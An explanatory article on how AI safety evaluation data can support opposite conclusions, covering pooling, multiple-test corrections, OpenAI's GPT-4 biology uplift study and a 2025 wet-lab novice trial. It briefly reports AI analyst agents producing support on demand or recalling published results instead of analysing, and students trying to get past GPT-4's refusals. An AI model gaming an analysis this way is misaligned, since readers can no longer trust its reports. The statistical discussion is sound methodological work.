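# How the same AI evaluation data can support opposite safety conclusions

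## From recorded answers to a safety conclusion

An AI safety evaluation is a test that records what an AI system does on a set of inputs, so that people can judge its abilities or safety. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run them. An evaluation might send a chatbot several hundred harmful requests and record whether it refuses, ask it virology exam questions, or give a software agent a task and log the commands it runs. Each question, request or task is an *item*. Each attempt by a model at an item is a *run*, and one item may have many runs.

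An AI evaluation produces a set of recorded answers and actions, and it takes a good deal more work to reach a conclusion such as "this model is safe to release". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes three steps in designing an evaluation: deciding what to measure, how to measure it, and what the results mean. Many of the measures are proxies. To assess whether a chatbot would help with a biological attack, for example, testers check whether it supplies relevant information or shortens the time someone needs to make a plan. Two people can accept every record as genuine, agree on the proxy, and still reach opposite conclusions, because several of the choices made in getting from the records to a conclusion have more than one defensible option.

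### A ranking that reverses

An invented example shows how far apart two honest readings of the same data can be. An evaluator has recorded 1,000 answers to harmful requests from each of two models, A and B, and has sorted the requests into mild and severe. Model A answered 18 of 900 mild requests unsafely (2%) and 30 of 100 severe ones (30%). Model B answered 1 of 100 mild requests unsafely (1%) and 180 of 900 severe ones (20%).

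Model B did better than Model A on both the mild and the severe requests. But when the two groups are combined, Model B looks almost four times worse. Its *unsafe rate*, the number of unsafe answers divided by a stated total, is 18.1%, compared with 4.8% for Model A.

Both calculations are correct. A pooled rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group. For Model A that gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, and for Model B it gives 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%. Model B's figure is high mostly because Model B got nine times as many severe requests. If the two groups are weighted equally, the order reverses, with 16% for Model A and 10.5% for Model B. The order also reverses under any other weighting that is the same for both models. If a share *s* of the requests is severe, Model A's rate is 2 + 28*s* percent and Model B's is 1 + 19*s* percent, so Model A is always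 worse, by 1 + 9*s* percentage points.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A well-known medical example compares two treatments for kidney stones. One succeeded more often than the other on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%), because doctors tended to use it on large stones, which are harder to treat.

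This reversal requires the two models to be scored on different mixes of requests, so it cannot occur when an evaluator gives both models the same items and keeps every answer. The mixes differ when the requests come from live traffic, when a developer changes the item set between releases, or when an analyst drops runs that crashed and one model crashed more often on the hard items. But weights can change a ranking even when the mix is the same. For example, if Model C fails on 1% of mild requests and 35% of severe ones, its overall failure rate is lower than Model A's when 90% of requests are mild (4.4% against 4.8%) but higher when mild and severe requests are weighted equally (18% against 16%). The order switches once severe requests make up more than a sixth of the total, and choosing that share is partly a judgment about how much severe failures matter.

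The choice between pooled and split rates depends partly on the question. A company that wants to know what share of last month's answers were unsafe needs the pooled rate, while someone choosing a model for a given kind of request needs the split rates. If Model B itself steers conversations from mild topics towards severe ones, severity is partly an effect of the model, and comparing the models within each level of severity hides some of the harm. An analyst cannot tell which of these situations applies from the counts alone and has to know how the records were produced.

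Researchers have begun to report the pattern in real evaluations. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Quality and safety were positively related in some model families and negatively related in others, so a correlation pooled over all the families is a poor basis for skipping safety tests on a shrunken model that still writes good answers. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but when split by context, they showed significant deterioration on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status where the context was ambiguous. Pooling hid this effect rather than reversing it, but a reader who saw only the pooled results would still have drawn the wrong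 conclusion.

### The steps in between

Grouping and weighting are middle steps in a sequence that starts with grading. A *grader* (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) labels each recorded answer safe or unsafe, right or wrong. The labels can depend heavily on the grader's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions to a single grader model. The share of answers labelled harmful for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version.

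The analyst next chooses the *denominator*, the total to divide by. Suppose 200 of Model A's 1,000 answers were too garbled to grade. Its 48 unsafe answers are then 4.8% of all answers but 6% of the gradable ones. The analyst also chooses how to group the answers, such as by severity, topic or language, and whether to report the groups separately or combine them, perhaps with results from other benchmarks, into one *composite score*. Combining can mislead even when it doesn't reverse a comparison. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly models' performance was spread over the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. Evenness varied widely, and on the uneven benchmarks the overall score was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model was.

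A rate also needs a *baseline* to compare it with. A 30% failure rate on severe requests looks alarming on its own, but encouraging if the model's predecessor failed on 60%. If the worry is that a model gives away dangerous knowledge, the relevant baseline may be a search engine. As CSET notes, testing whether a model can supply information does not measure how easily people could find it elsewhere.

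After that, the analyst estimates the uncertainty, draws a chart and describes the result in words. Experiments with readers suggest that the chart and the description are more than presentation. The description also requires the largest inference. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes that readers of AI evaluations ask two questions from scientific journal clubs: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Her example is the capital of Laos. Picking Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome doesn't show the same thing as naming it unprompted. A multiple-choice score therefore supports "the model selects correct answers" better than it supports "the model knows the subject".

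### Differences, ratios and uncertainty

A comparison can be expressed in several standard ways, even when the grades, groups and denominators are fixed. The table applies them to the invented example, always comparing Model A against Model B. The intervals and P values come from the usual large-sample formulas, assuming that all runs are independent.

| Measure | Mild requests | Severe requests | Pooled |
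|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rates, A and B | 2% and 1% | 30% and 20% | 4.8% and 18.1% |
| Difference (A minus B) | 1 pp | 10 pp | −13.3 pp |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | −1.2 to 3.2 pp | 0.6 to 19.4 pp | −16.0 to −10.6 pp |
| P value | 0.49 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

A *percentage point* (pp) is the unit for the difference between two percentages. The *risk ratio* is one rate divided by the other. The difference and the ratio can lead to different conclusions about where Model A's disadvantage is greater. The risk ratio is higher on mild requests, where Model A fails twice as often as Model B, but the difference in percentage points is ten times greater on severe requests.

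The *odds ratio* uses odds in place of rates. Model A's odds of an unsafe answer to a severe request are 30 to 70 and Model B's are 180 to 720, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. The odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio when events are rare, but it is further from 1 than the risk ratio when they are common, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will exaggerate the effect. Researchers use the odds ratio anyway because logistic regression, a common statistical method, produces it directly.

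A *confidence interval* is a range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. A *P value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no difference between the models. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when P is below 0.05. Researchers who run many comparisons have to decide whether to correct for how many they ran.

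On mild requests the P value is 0.49, so one analyst may truthfully write that there was "no significant difference" and another that Model A failed twice as often. Neither statement shows that the models are equally safe on mild requests, since the interval includes the possibility that Model A is about 3 points worse. The pooled comparison has by far the smallest P value in the table, but it ranks the models the wrong way round if the question is which one handles a given request better. The small P value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the pooled difference, but it doesn't show that the ranking answers that question.

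The width of an interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators can estimate both from the same answers, but the interval for the wider universe is larger because another draw of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST applied the distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks and observed that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. In such a case, an evaluator could correctly report that one model is better on the benchmark, and also that the same answers don't show which is better on similar questions in general.

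### Old records and new ones

People who disagree about an evaluation often confuse three situations. A *reanalysis* grades, counts, groups or weights the existing records differently. A *redescription* presents the same numbers with a different chart or wording. For example, "Model B fails on one severe request in five" becomes "Model B handles 80% of severe requests safely". A *retest* runs the model again under different conditions, such as another prompt, more attempts per item, or a new scaffold (the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or checks answers).

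Reanalysis and redescription would still be possible if the developer had deleted the model, but a retest would not. Only reanalysis and redescription therefore involve "the same data" in the strict sense. Having a new grader label old answers counts as reanalysis, since the tested model does nothing new.

A retest with a different result need not contradict the first test. A model may refuse nearly every harmful request when users ask plainly and far fewer when they disguise the request, and both rates can be accurate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes and their partners, distinguishes between judging outputs and generating them. Evaluators should always judge the outputs of different models by the same criteria and with the same graders. Whether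 they should also hold prompts and settings constant depends on their aim, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The guidance places the interpretation of results outside its scope.

### Many analysts, one data set

Reanalysis can change conclusions in any field that works with data. In a well-known example from football, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 146,028 player–referee pairs, drawn from 3,147 referees and 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

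The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly fewer red cards for the darkest-skinned players, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect towards more red cards for dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, height or age. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the marks they gave each other's methods explained little of the variation in results.

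The split of 20 to 9 exaggerates the disagreement. Two teams arrived at the same odds ratio, 1.28, but only one result was significant, because its interval ran from 1.04 to 1.57 while the other's ran from 0.77 to 2.13. The largest estimate, 2.93, was not significant either, with an interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Many of the intervals overlap, and much of the apparent conflict comes from labeling similar estimates as either significant or not.

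The question was also ambiguous. One analyst could take it to be about the raw gap in red cards, and another about the gap between players with the same position and playing time, which is closer to a question about discrimination. When the question is interpreted in only one way, hundreds of alternative analyses of the football data give a much narrower range of answers.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) provide some evidence that a precise question would not have removed the disagreement entirely. They replaced the human teams with AI agents that write and run their own analysis code, and told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents worked on three data sets: the football records, a randomised trial of AI-assisted programming, and a long-running American election survey. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a check by a separate AI auditor. The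 results of the runs that passed still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on the election survey they differed even on the direction of the effect.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Agents told to find the strongest possible support declared the hypothesis supported in more of their runs than agents told to be sceptical, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. These figures are closer to a worst case than to normal practice, since the most extreme instruction amounted to an order to produce support by any means, and the auditor rejected 57% of the runs that followed it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The football part is also weaker because the published result is famous, and in pilot runs some agents recalled it from training data instead of analysing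 anything.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced such disagreement to its sources. They had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about trading in one American exchange-traded fund between 2015 and 2024. The middle half of the estimates of growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice of whether to count volume in dollars or shares accounted for 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the span was a quarter of a percentage point or less. For market efficiency, the choice of whether to ignore the sign of a correlation moved the median estimate from a decline of 0.6% a year to a rise of 1.6%. Written peer review by other AI agents barely reduced the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it, but largely because the agents copied those reports.

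A conflict between two readings of one evaluation may therefore come down to one or two choices that a reader can name. But for the hypothesis about the realized spread, a measure of trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variance. Analysts can also agree on an estimate and still reach different conclusions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with human teams on a question about immigration and social policy. The agents' estimates stayed broadly in line with the human consensus, but their weak point was the rule for turning an estimate into a conclusion.

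Football, finance and immigration are areas where analysts have a lot of freedom, so these studies may overstate how fragile results usually are. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, covered a broader sample. It took one claim from each of 100 published studies, and at least five analysts independently reanalysed each claim. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only 34 of the 100 claims held up in every reanalysis.

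Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. Most AI evaluations resemble experiments in that the evaluator picks the items and can give the same ones to every model. This removes much of the need for the control variables that the football teams disagreed about. But in an AI evaluation someone first has to decide whether an answer was unsafe, while the football teams never had to argue about whether a player had received a red card.

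## OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study

In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4, then its most capable model, could help someone create a biological threat. Critics mostly accepted the experiment and the grading but disputed the statistics, because one defensible test found a significant effect of GPT-4 and another did not. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much more capable models, so the study is outdated as evidence about AI and biology. But researchers still disagree about how to test for a rare and severe danger, and developers still draw similar conclusions from even smaller trials.

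### Design and results

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The comparison measures *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone.

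Each participant had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). The tasks tested whether people could find information, not whether they could carry out the stages. A later trial put novices in a laboratory.

A specialist from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and a second specialist confirmed the scores. Neither knew which participants had used GPT-4. The other two measures were how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

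With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 among experts and 0.41 among students, but OpenAI suspected that part of this gain came from the length of model-written answers, since people searching the web don't write down everything they find. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, time taken or perceived difficulty.

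The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. Some students spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' larger gain could come from their expertise, the less restricted model, or both.

OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Further down, it wrote that the research-only model may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats. Most readers took away the first statement, and some made it stronger. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, kept OpenAI's "at most". The newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", which treats a gain that might be due to chance as no gain. By the end of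 the year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, had listed the study under "no statistically significant uplift". They noted the small samples in this research, but still concluded that the available evidence suggested no immediate risk from current language models.

### The correction for multiple tests

The phrase "not statistically significant" depends on a correction OpenAI applied. When there is no real difference, a test with a cut-off of 0.05 gives a false alarm one time in twenty. The chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of tests. For *k* independent tests, it is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 23% for five tests and 92% for fifty.

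Drug regulators worry about this because a company could test a drug on many outcomes and advertise the one that came out well. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European drug regulator EMEA, gives an example in which testing five subgroups at a stricter cut-off of 0.025 still leaves a 12% chance of at least one false positive.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so that each of *k* tests has to reach 0.05/*k*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

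OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on every measure, for each task and each cohort. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts could make 50 tests, which would bring the cut-off down to 0.001. OpenAI did not state the number it divided by, and the cut-off changes a great deal with the set of tests that an analyst decides to count together:

| Tests counted together | Number | Chance of a false alarm without correction, if independent | Bonferroni cut-off |
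|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, one cohort | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Total accuracy, both cohorts | 2 | 10% | 0.025 |
| Accuracy on each task, both cohorts | 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
| All measures on each task, both cohorts | 50 | 92% | 0.001 |

None of the differences met OpenAI's corrected cut-off. But OpenAI added in a footnote to the accuracy result that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". It gave no P value and didn't specify whether it meant the difference for experts, students or everyone together. It probably didn't mean the students' gain alone. With 25 people in each group, their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if their average scores were very similar, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of no more than about half a point. The experts' gain of 0.88 would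 be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 points.

The same graded answers therefore gave a statistically significant result or not depending on whether OpenAI tested one hypothesis or many.

A stricter cut-off also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by 0.7 standard deviations, which most researchers would call fairly large. With 25 people in each group and a one-sided test (one that looks only for improvement, as OpenAI's did), the chance of detecting that effect is almost 80% at a cut-off of 0.05 but about 23% at 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was too small to detect anything but very large effects.

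### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued soon afterwards that the study should worry readers more than comfort them. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction, which he thought suits researchers who make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one worked. He said OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people with GPT-4 would be more accurate, and needed only one test to check it.

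This objection is largely right. EMEA also exempts a trial that compares two groups on one measure and names its single hypothesis in advance. The correction was probably too strict for OpenAI's data because the same people did all five tasks. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, so the tests partly overlap, and the true chance of a false alarm is lower than Bonferroni's upper limit.

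But the exemption depends on choosing the test before seeing the results, and OpenAI doesn't report having done so. It listed five measures without naming a main one. If completeness had shown a large gain and accuracy none, a critic could just as easily have argued for testing total completeness alone. If the totals for all five measures in both cohorts are equally eligible, there are ten tests and the cut-off is 0.005, and readers can't tell from the footnote whether total accuracy would pass. Marcus himself asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, one the researchers commit to publicly before collecting data.

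Marcus also objected to OpenAI's second analysis, which counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. He called the threshold arbitrary and pointed out that thresholds throw away information, since a 7 counts the same as a 1. OpenAI did try other thresholds. The results at 7 were similar to those at 8, and on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful comparison. Counting high scores also shows whether people got close to a working answer, which the average can't show. If GPT-4 raises people's scores from 2 to 4, the average rises but nobody gets close. In its guidance on clinical trials, the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends both comparing averages and counting values beyond a threshold when analyzing laboratory safety data.

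Marcus found a more alarming figure by counting the experts who reached the 8-point threshold. On the formulation task, 1 of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached it, compared with 4 of the 25 with GPT-4. Marcus wrote that experts were "four times more likely to succeed" with the model. The arithmetic is correct, but OpenAI treated 8 points as a level of concern and only 10 as success.

The difference is 12 percentage points, or three people. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce it. Five of the 50 experts reached the threshold. If GPT-4 had no effect, those five would be spread at random across the two groups. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five people out of 50. In 316,250 of them, exactly four come from the GPT-4 group, and in 53,130 all five do. The chance of at least four is therefore 369,380 / 2,118,760, or about 0.17.

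A P value of 0.17 is not statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 31 percentage points for the gain, and from about 0.5 to 33 for the ratio. If one more expert in the internet-only group had scored 8, the ratio would have dropped from 4 to 2. Marcus also picked the formulation task from ten combinations of task and cohort after seeing the results, which is what corrections for multiple tests guard against. The data are compatible with both no effect on formulation and a large, worrying one.

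Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, list an uplift ratio of 1.15 for the same study. Their ratio is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, so it reflects how well people did in general. Marcus's ratio of 4 reflects how many experts reached a high score on one task. A reader who saw only one of these ratios would get a very different idea of how much GPT-4 helped, depending on which one it was.

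#### Five coins or one

Marcus also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Five fair coins all land tails about 3% of the time (1 in 32), so he considered the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The calculation assumes that different experts did each task, but the same 25 people with GPT-4 and the same 25 without it did all five. Random assignment can by chance put slightly stronger researchers in one group, and they would then tend to do better on every task, with or without the model. In the extreme case, where each person's score on one task fully determines their scores on the rest, the five tasks amount to a single coin flip, and the GPT-4 group has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring higher on all five by chance alone.

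A person's scores on different tasks are probably correlated, but not perfectly. If the correlation between any two tasks is 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned), the chance that the GPT-4 group leads on all five tasks by luck is 1 in 6, or about 17%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but any positive correlation raises that chance above 1 in 32.

The same problem affects an argument that Marcus quotes from a colleague, who expected a "massively significant" overall effect because nine of the ten comparisons across both cohorts favoured GPT-4. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, nine or more would favour it about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between comparisons within each cohort, that would rise to about 8%.

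A better method is to add up each person's five accuracy scores and compare the totals of the 25 people with GPT-4 to those of the 25 without it. Each person then counts once, and the spread of the totals reflects how closely the tasks are related. OpenAI had already reported this total-accuracy test in its footnote, so the coin argument adds nothing to Marcus's best evidence.

Marcus's reading of the two cohorts is also weaker. He concluded that experts do get help and that non-experts are less of a worry, because few of them reached the threshold. But the students used the version of GPT-4 that sometimes refused requests, so their lower scores don't show what a non-expert could do with an unrestricted model.

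But Marcus was right that groups of 25 are too small to rule out an effect, and OpenAI agreed that its sample was a limitation. Walsh (2024), reviewing the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the same point and added that the scoring could understate what people knew. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so they could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. Walsh suggested studying which steps people missed and why. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which was also too small a study for significant results, similarly recommends that researchers focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance.

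### The cost of a missed danger

A false positive is an alarm about a harmless model, which may delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards. A false negative is a dangerous model that passes the test. OpenAI wrote that false negatives could be much worse here because the study was meant to be a tripwire, and that common statistical methods are designed mainly to prevent false positives. It did not settle which methods to use instead.

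Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five gives an uplift of 0.7 standard deviations and the rest give none, and that an evaluator tests each model once with groups of 25. For every 100 models tested, tightening the significance cut-off from 0.05 to 0.001 avoids about 4 false alarms but misses about 11 additional dangerous models. The stricter cut-off is worthwhile only if a false alarm does nearly three times as much harm as a missed danger. If a missed danger does more harm, as OpenAI suggested, the stricter cut-off is the wrong choice.

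Drug regulators reached a similar view about side effects long ago. The EMEA calls correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when researchers run many tests to flag a drug's possible risks. The FDA is more cautious and considers such corrections appropriate when researchers test hypotheses about safety. But it also says that missed effects are usually the greater concern, and that confidence intervals are better than tests for ruling out unacceptable harm.

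But if OpenAI kept all 50 tests and dropped the correction, using a cut-off of 0.05 for each, at least one test would raise an alarm for almost any model, even a useless one, and people would learn to ignore the alarms. A single main test on each person's total score, chosen in advance, keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and avoids the loss of sensitivity caused by a cut-off of 0.001. However, a total can hide help with one stage. If a model adds 2 points on one task and nothing on the other four, the average rises by only 0.4. An evaluator who thinks one stage is the real obstacle for an attacker should make that stage a main test too, and accept a slightly stricter cut-off for each.

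Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections and want researchers to publish P values with and without them, so readers can see how much the correction matters. They also ask for studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. For an effect of 0.7 standard deviations and a one-sided test at 0.05, that requires about 45 people in each group, nearly twice as many as OpenAI had.

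For a result that is not significant, they recommend an equivalence test. The researchers decide beforehand how large an uplift would matter, and call the model safe on this measure only if the data rule out an uplift of that size. With a limit of 1 point, the results for experts in OpenAI's study would almost certainly have failed the test, because the estimated gain was 0.88 and the uncertainty was wide. With a limit of 3 points, they might well have passed. OpenAI wrote that it did not know what level of increased access to information would be dangerous, and statistical methods cannot determine that level.

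An evaluator who skips this step can end up rewarding developers for running small studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and of meaningful size. This rule prevents a developer from reacting to noise, but it also makes a developer less likely to find material uplift if it tests fewer people, however dangerous the model is.

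*Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, gives a current example of the problem. Ten novices worked on a biological planning task with Reflection's model, Beam, and ten others with a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over existing resources. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, which accounts for most of the gap between the average scores of 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users.

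Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and the result not significant, then concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zeros are some evidence that most novices got little help, but only weak evidence about the occasional person who gets a lot. If a model brought one novice in five to a dangerous level, a group of ten would still include no such person about 11% of the time. In this trial, one person scored far above the rest, and Reflection treated that score as an outlier.

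## The 2026 wet-lab trial of novices

Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial than OpenAI's or Reflection's. For eight weeks, 153 novices tried to carry out biological procedures in a laboratory instead of writing about them. Active Site had registered one main outcome before the trial started, as Marcus wanted OpenAI to do. People still drew different conclusions, because the AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on almost everything else.

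### A main outcome with nine successes

Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All had four hours of training in using AI before they learned their group.

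Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants worked alone, without protocols, in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that someone who fails any one of these tasks fails to make the virus.

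| Outcome | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.76 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
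| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

The P values come from one-sided tests. None is below 0.05.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result depends on very few people. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the completion rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without, and the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. For the difference to be statistically significant, 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish, a rate about 2.6 times the internet group's.

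Active Site's pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. Completion rates in the trial were much lower. At those rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, or a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

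"No significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect". The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from a cut of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase, and the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. This is good evidence against the gain of more than 20 points that Active Site had planned for, but it doesn't rule out a small one. To conclude that AI made no meaningful difference, Active Site would have needed an equivalence test.

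### Did AI help with cell culture?

The strongest result for a single task is in cell culture, and whether it is statistically significant depends partly on which participants the analyst includes. The P value is 0.059 among everyone randomised and 0.025 among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that smaller group, 51 of 64 people succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it.

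Few of the 25 people left out of the second analysis succeeded (2 of 13 with AI and 2 of 12 without). Removing them raised both groups' success rates and widened the gap from 14 to 17 percentage points.

Trial statisticians usually prefer to count everyone randomised, because participants decide whether to keep attending after they know which group they are in. If AI led weaker participants to give up sooner, the remaining AI users would look better than they should. This is less of a worry here because the same number of people stayed in each group. One argument for counting only those who stayed is that someone planning an attack would presumably be persistent. But Active Site had specified that its primary analysis would count everyone randomised.

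The choice of test also matters, because the cell culture result could have been significant under the original plan. Active Site first registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works badly when few people succeed. It switched to Fisher's exact test before anyone on the analysis team knew who had used AI. The switch made sense for the main outcome, which had nine successes. For cell culture, 95 of 153 people succeeded, so the approximation would have been adequate. The simplest version of the z-test gives a P value of about 0.04 when everyone randomised is included.

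Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple tests because, they argued, each task measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four single-task outcomes they had registered as secondary would lower the significance cut-off to 0.0125, and the cell culture result would then not be significant, whichever test and set of participants were used.

I would not make much of which side of 0.05 the result falls on.

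The gap is the same either way. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. AI probably gave novices some help with cell culture, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it helped with the other four tasks.

### A pooled estimate that points the other way

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It estimates each person's chance of success at each task from the task's difficulty, the person's general skill and whether they had AI. The model allows the effect of AI to differ between tasks but assumes the effects are similar, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the other tasks.

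For the three core tasks together, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The raw counts for the same outcome give 0.79. The same records therefore suggest that AI slightly lowered completion if the analyst uses only the nine completions, or that it raised completion by about a third if the analyst also uses the other results.

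Most readers quote a third figure, 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. It is the model's prediction for a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind, not an estimate for the full workflow. Under the model, the probability that AI helps on such a task is 85.5%.

Borrowing information across tasks is reasonable if AI helps with each in roughly the same way. Molecular cloning may be an exception. It was the only task on which the AI group did worse, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for it. If AI helps with cell culture but misleads people about cloning, good results in cell culture are weak evidence of how AI affects cloning. The interval for cloning is too wide to show whether that happened.

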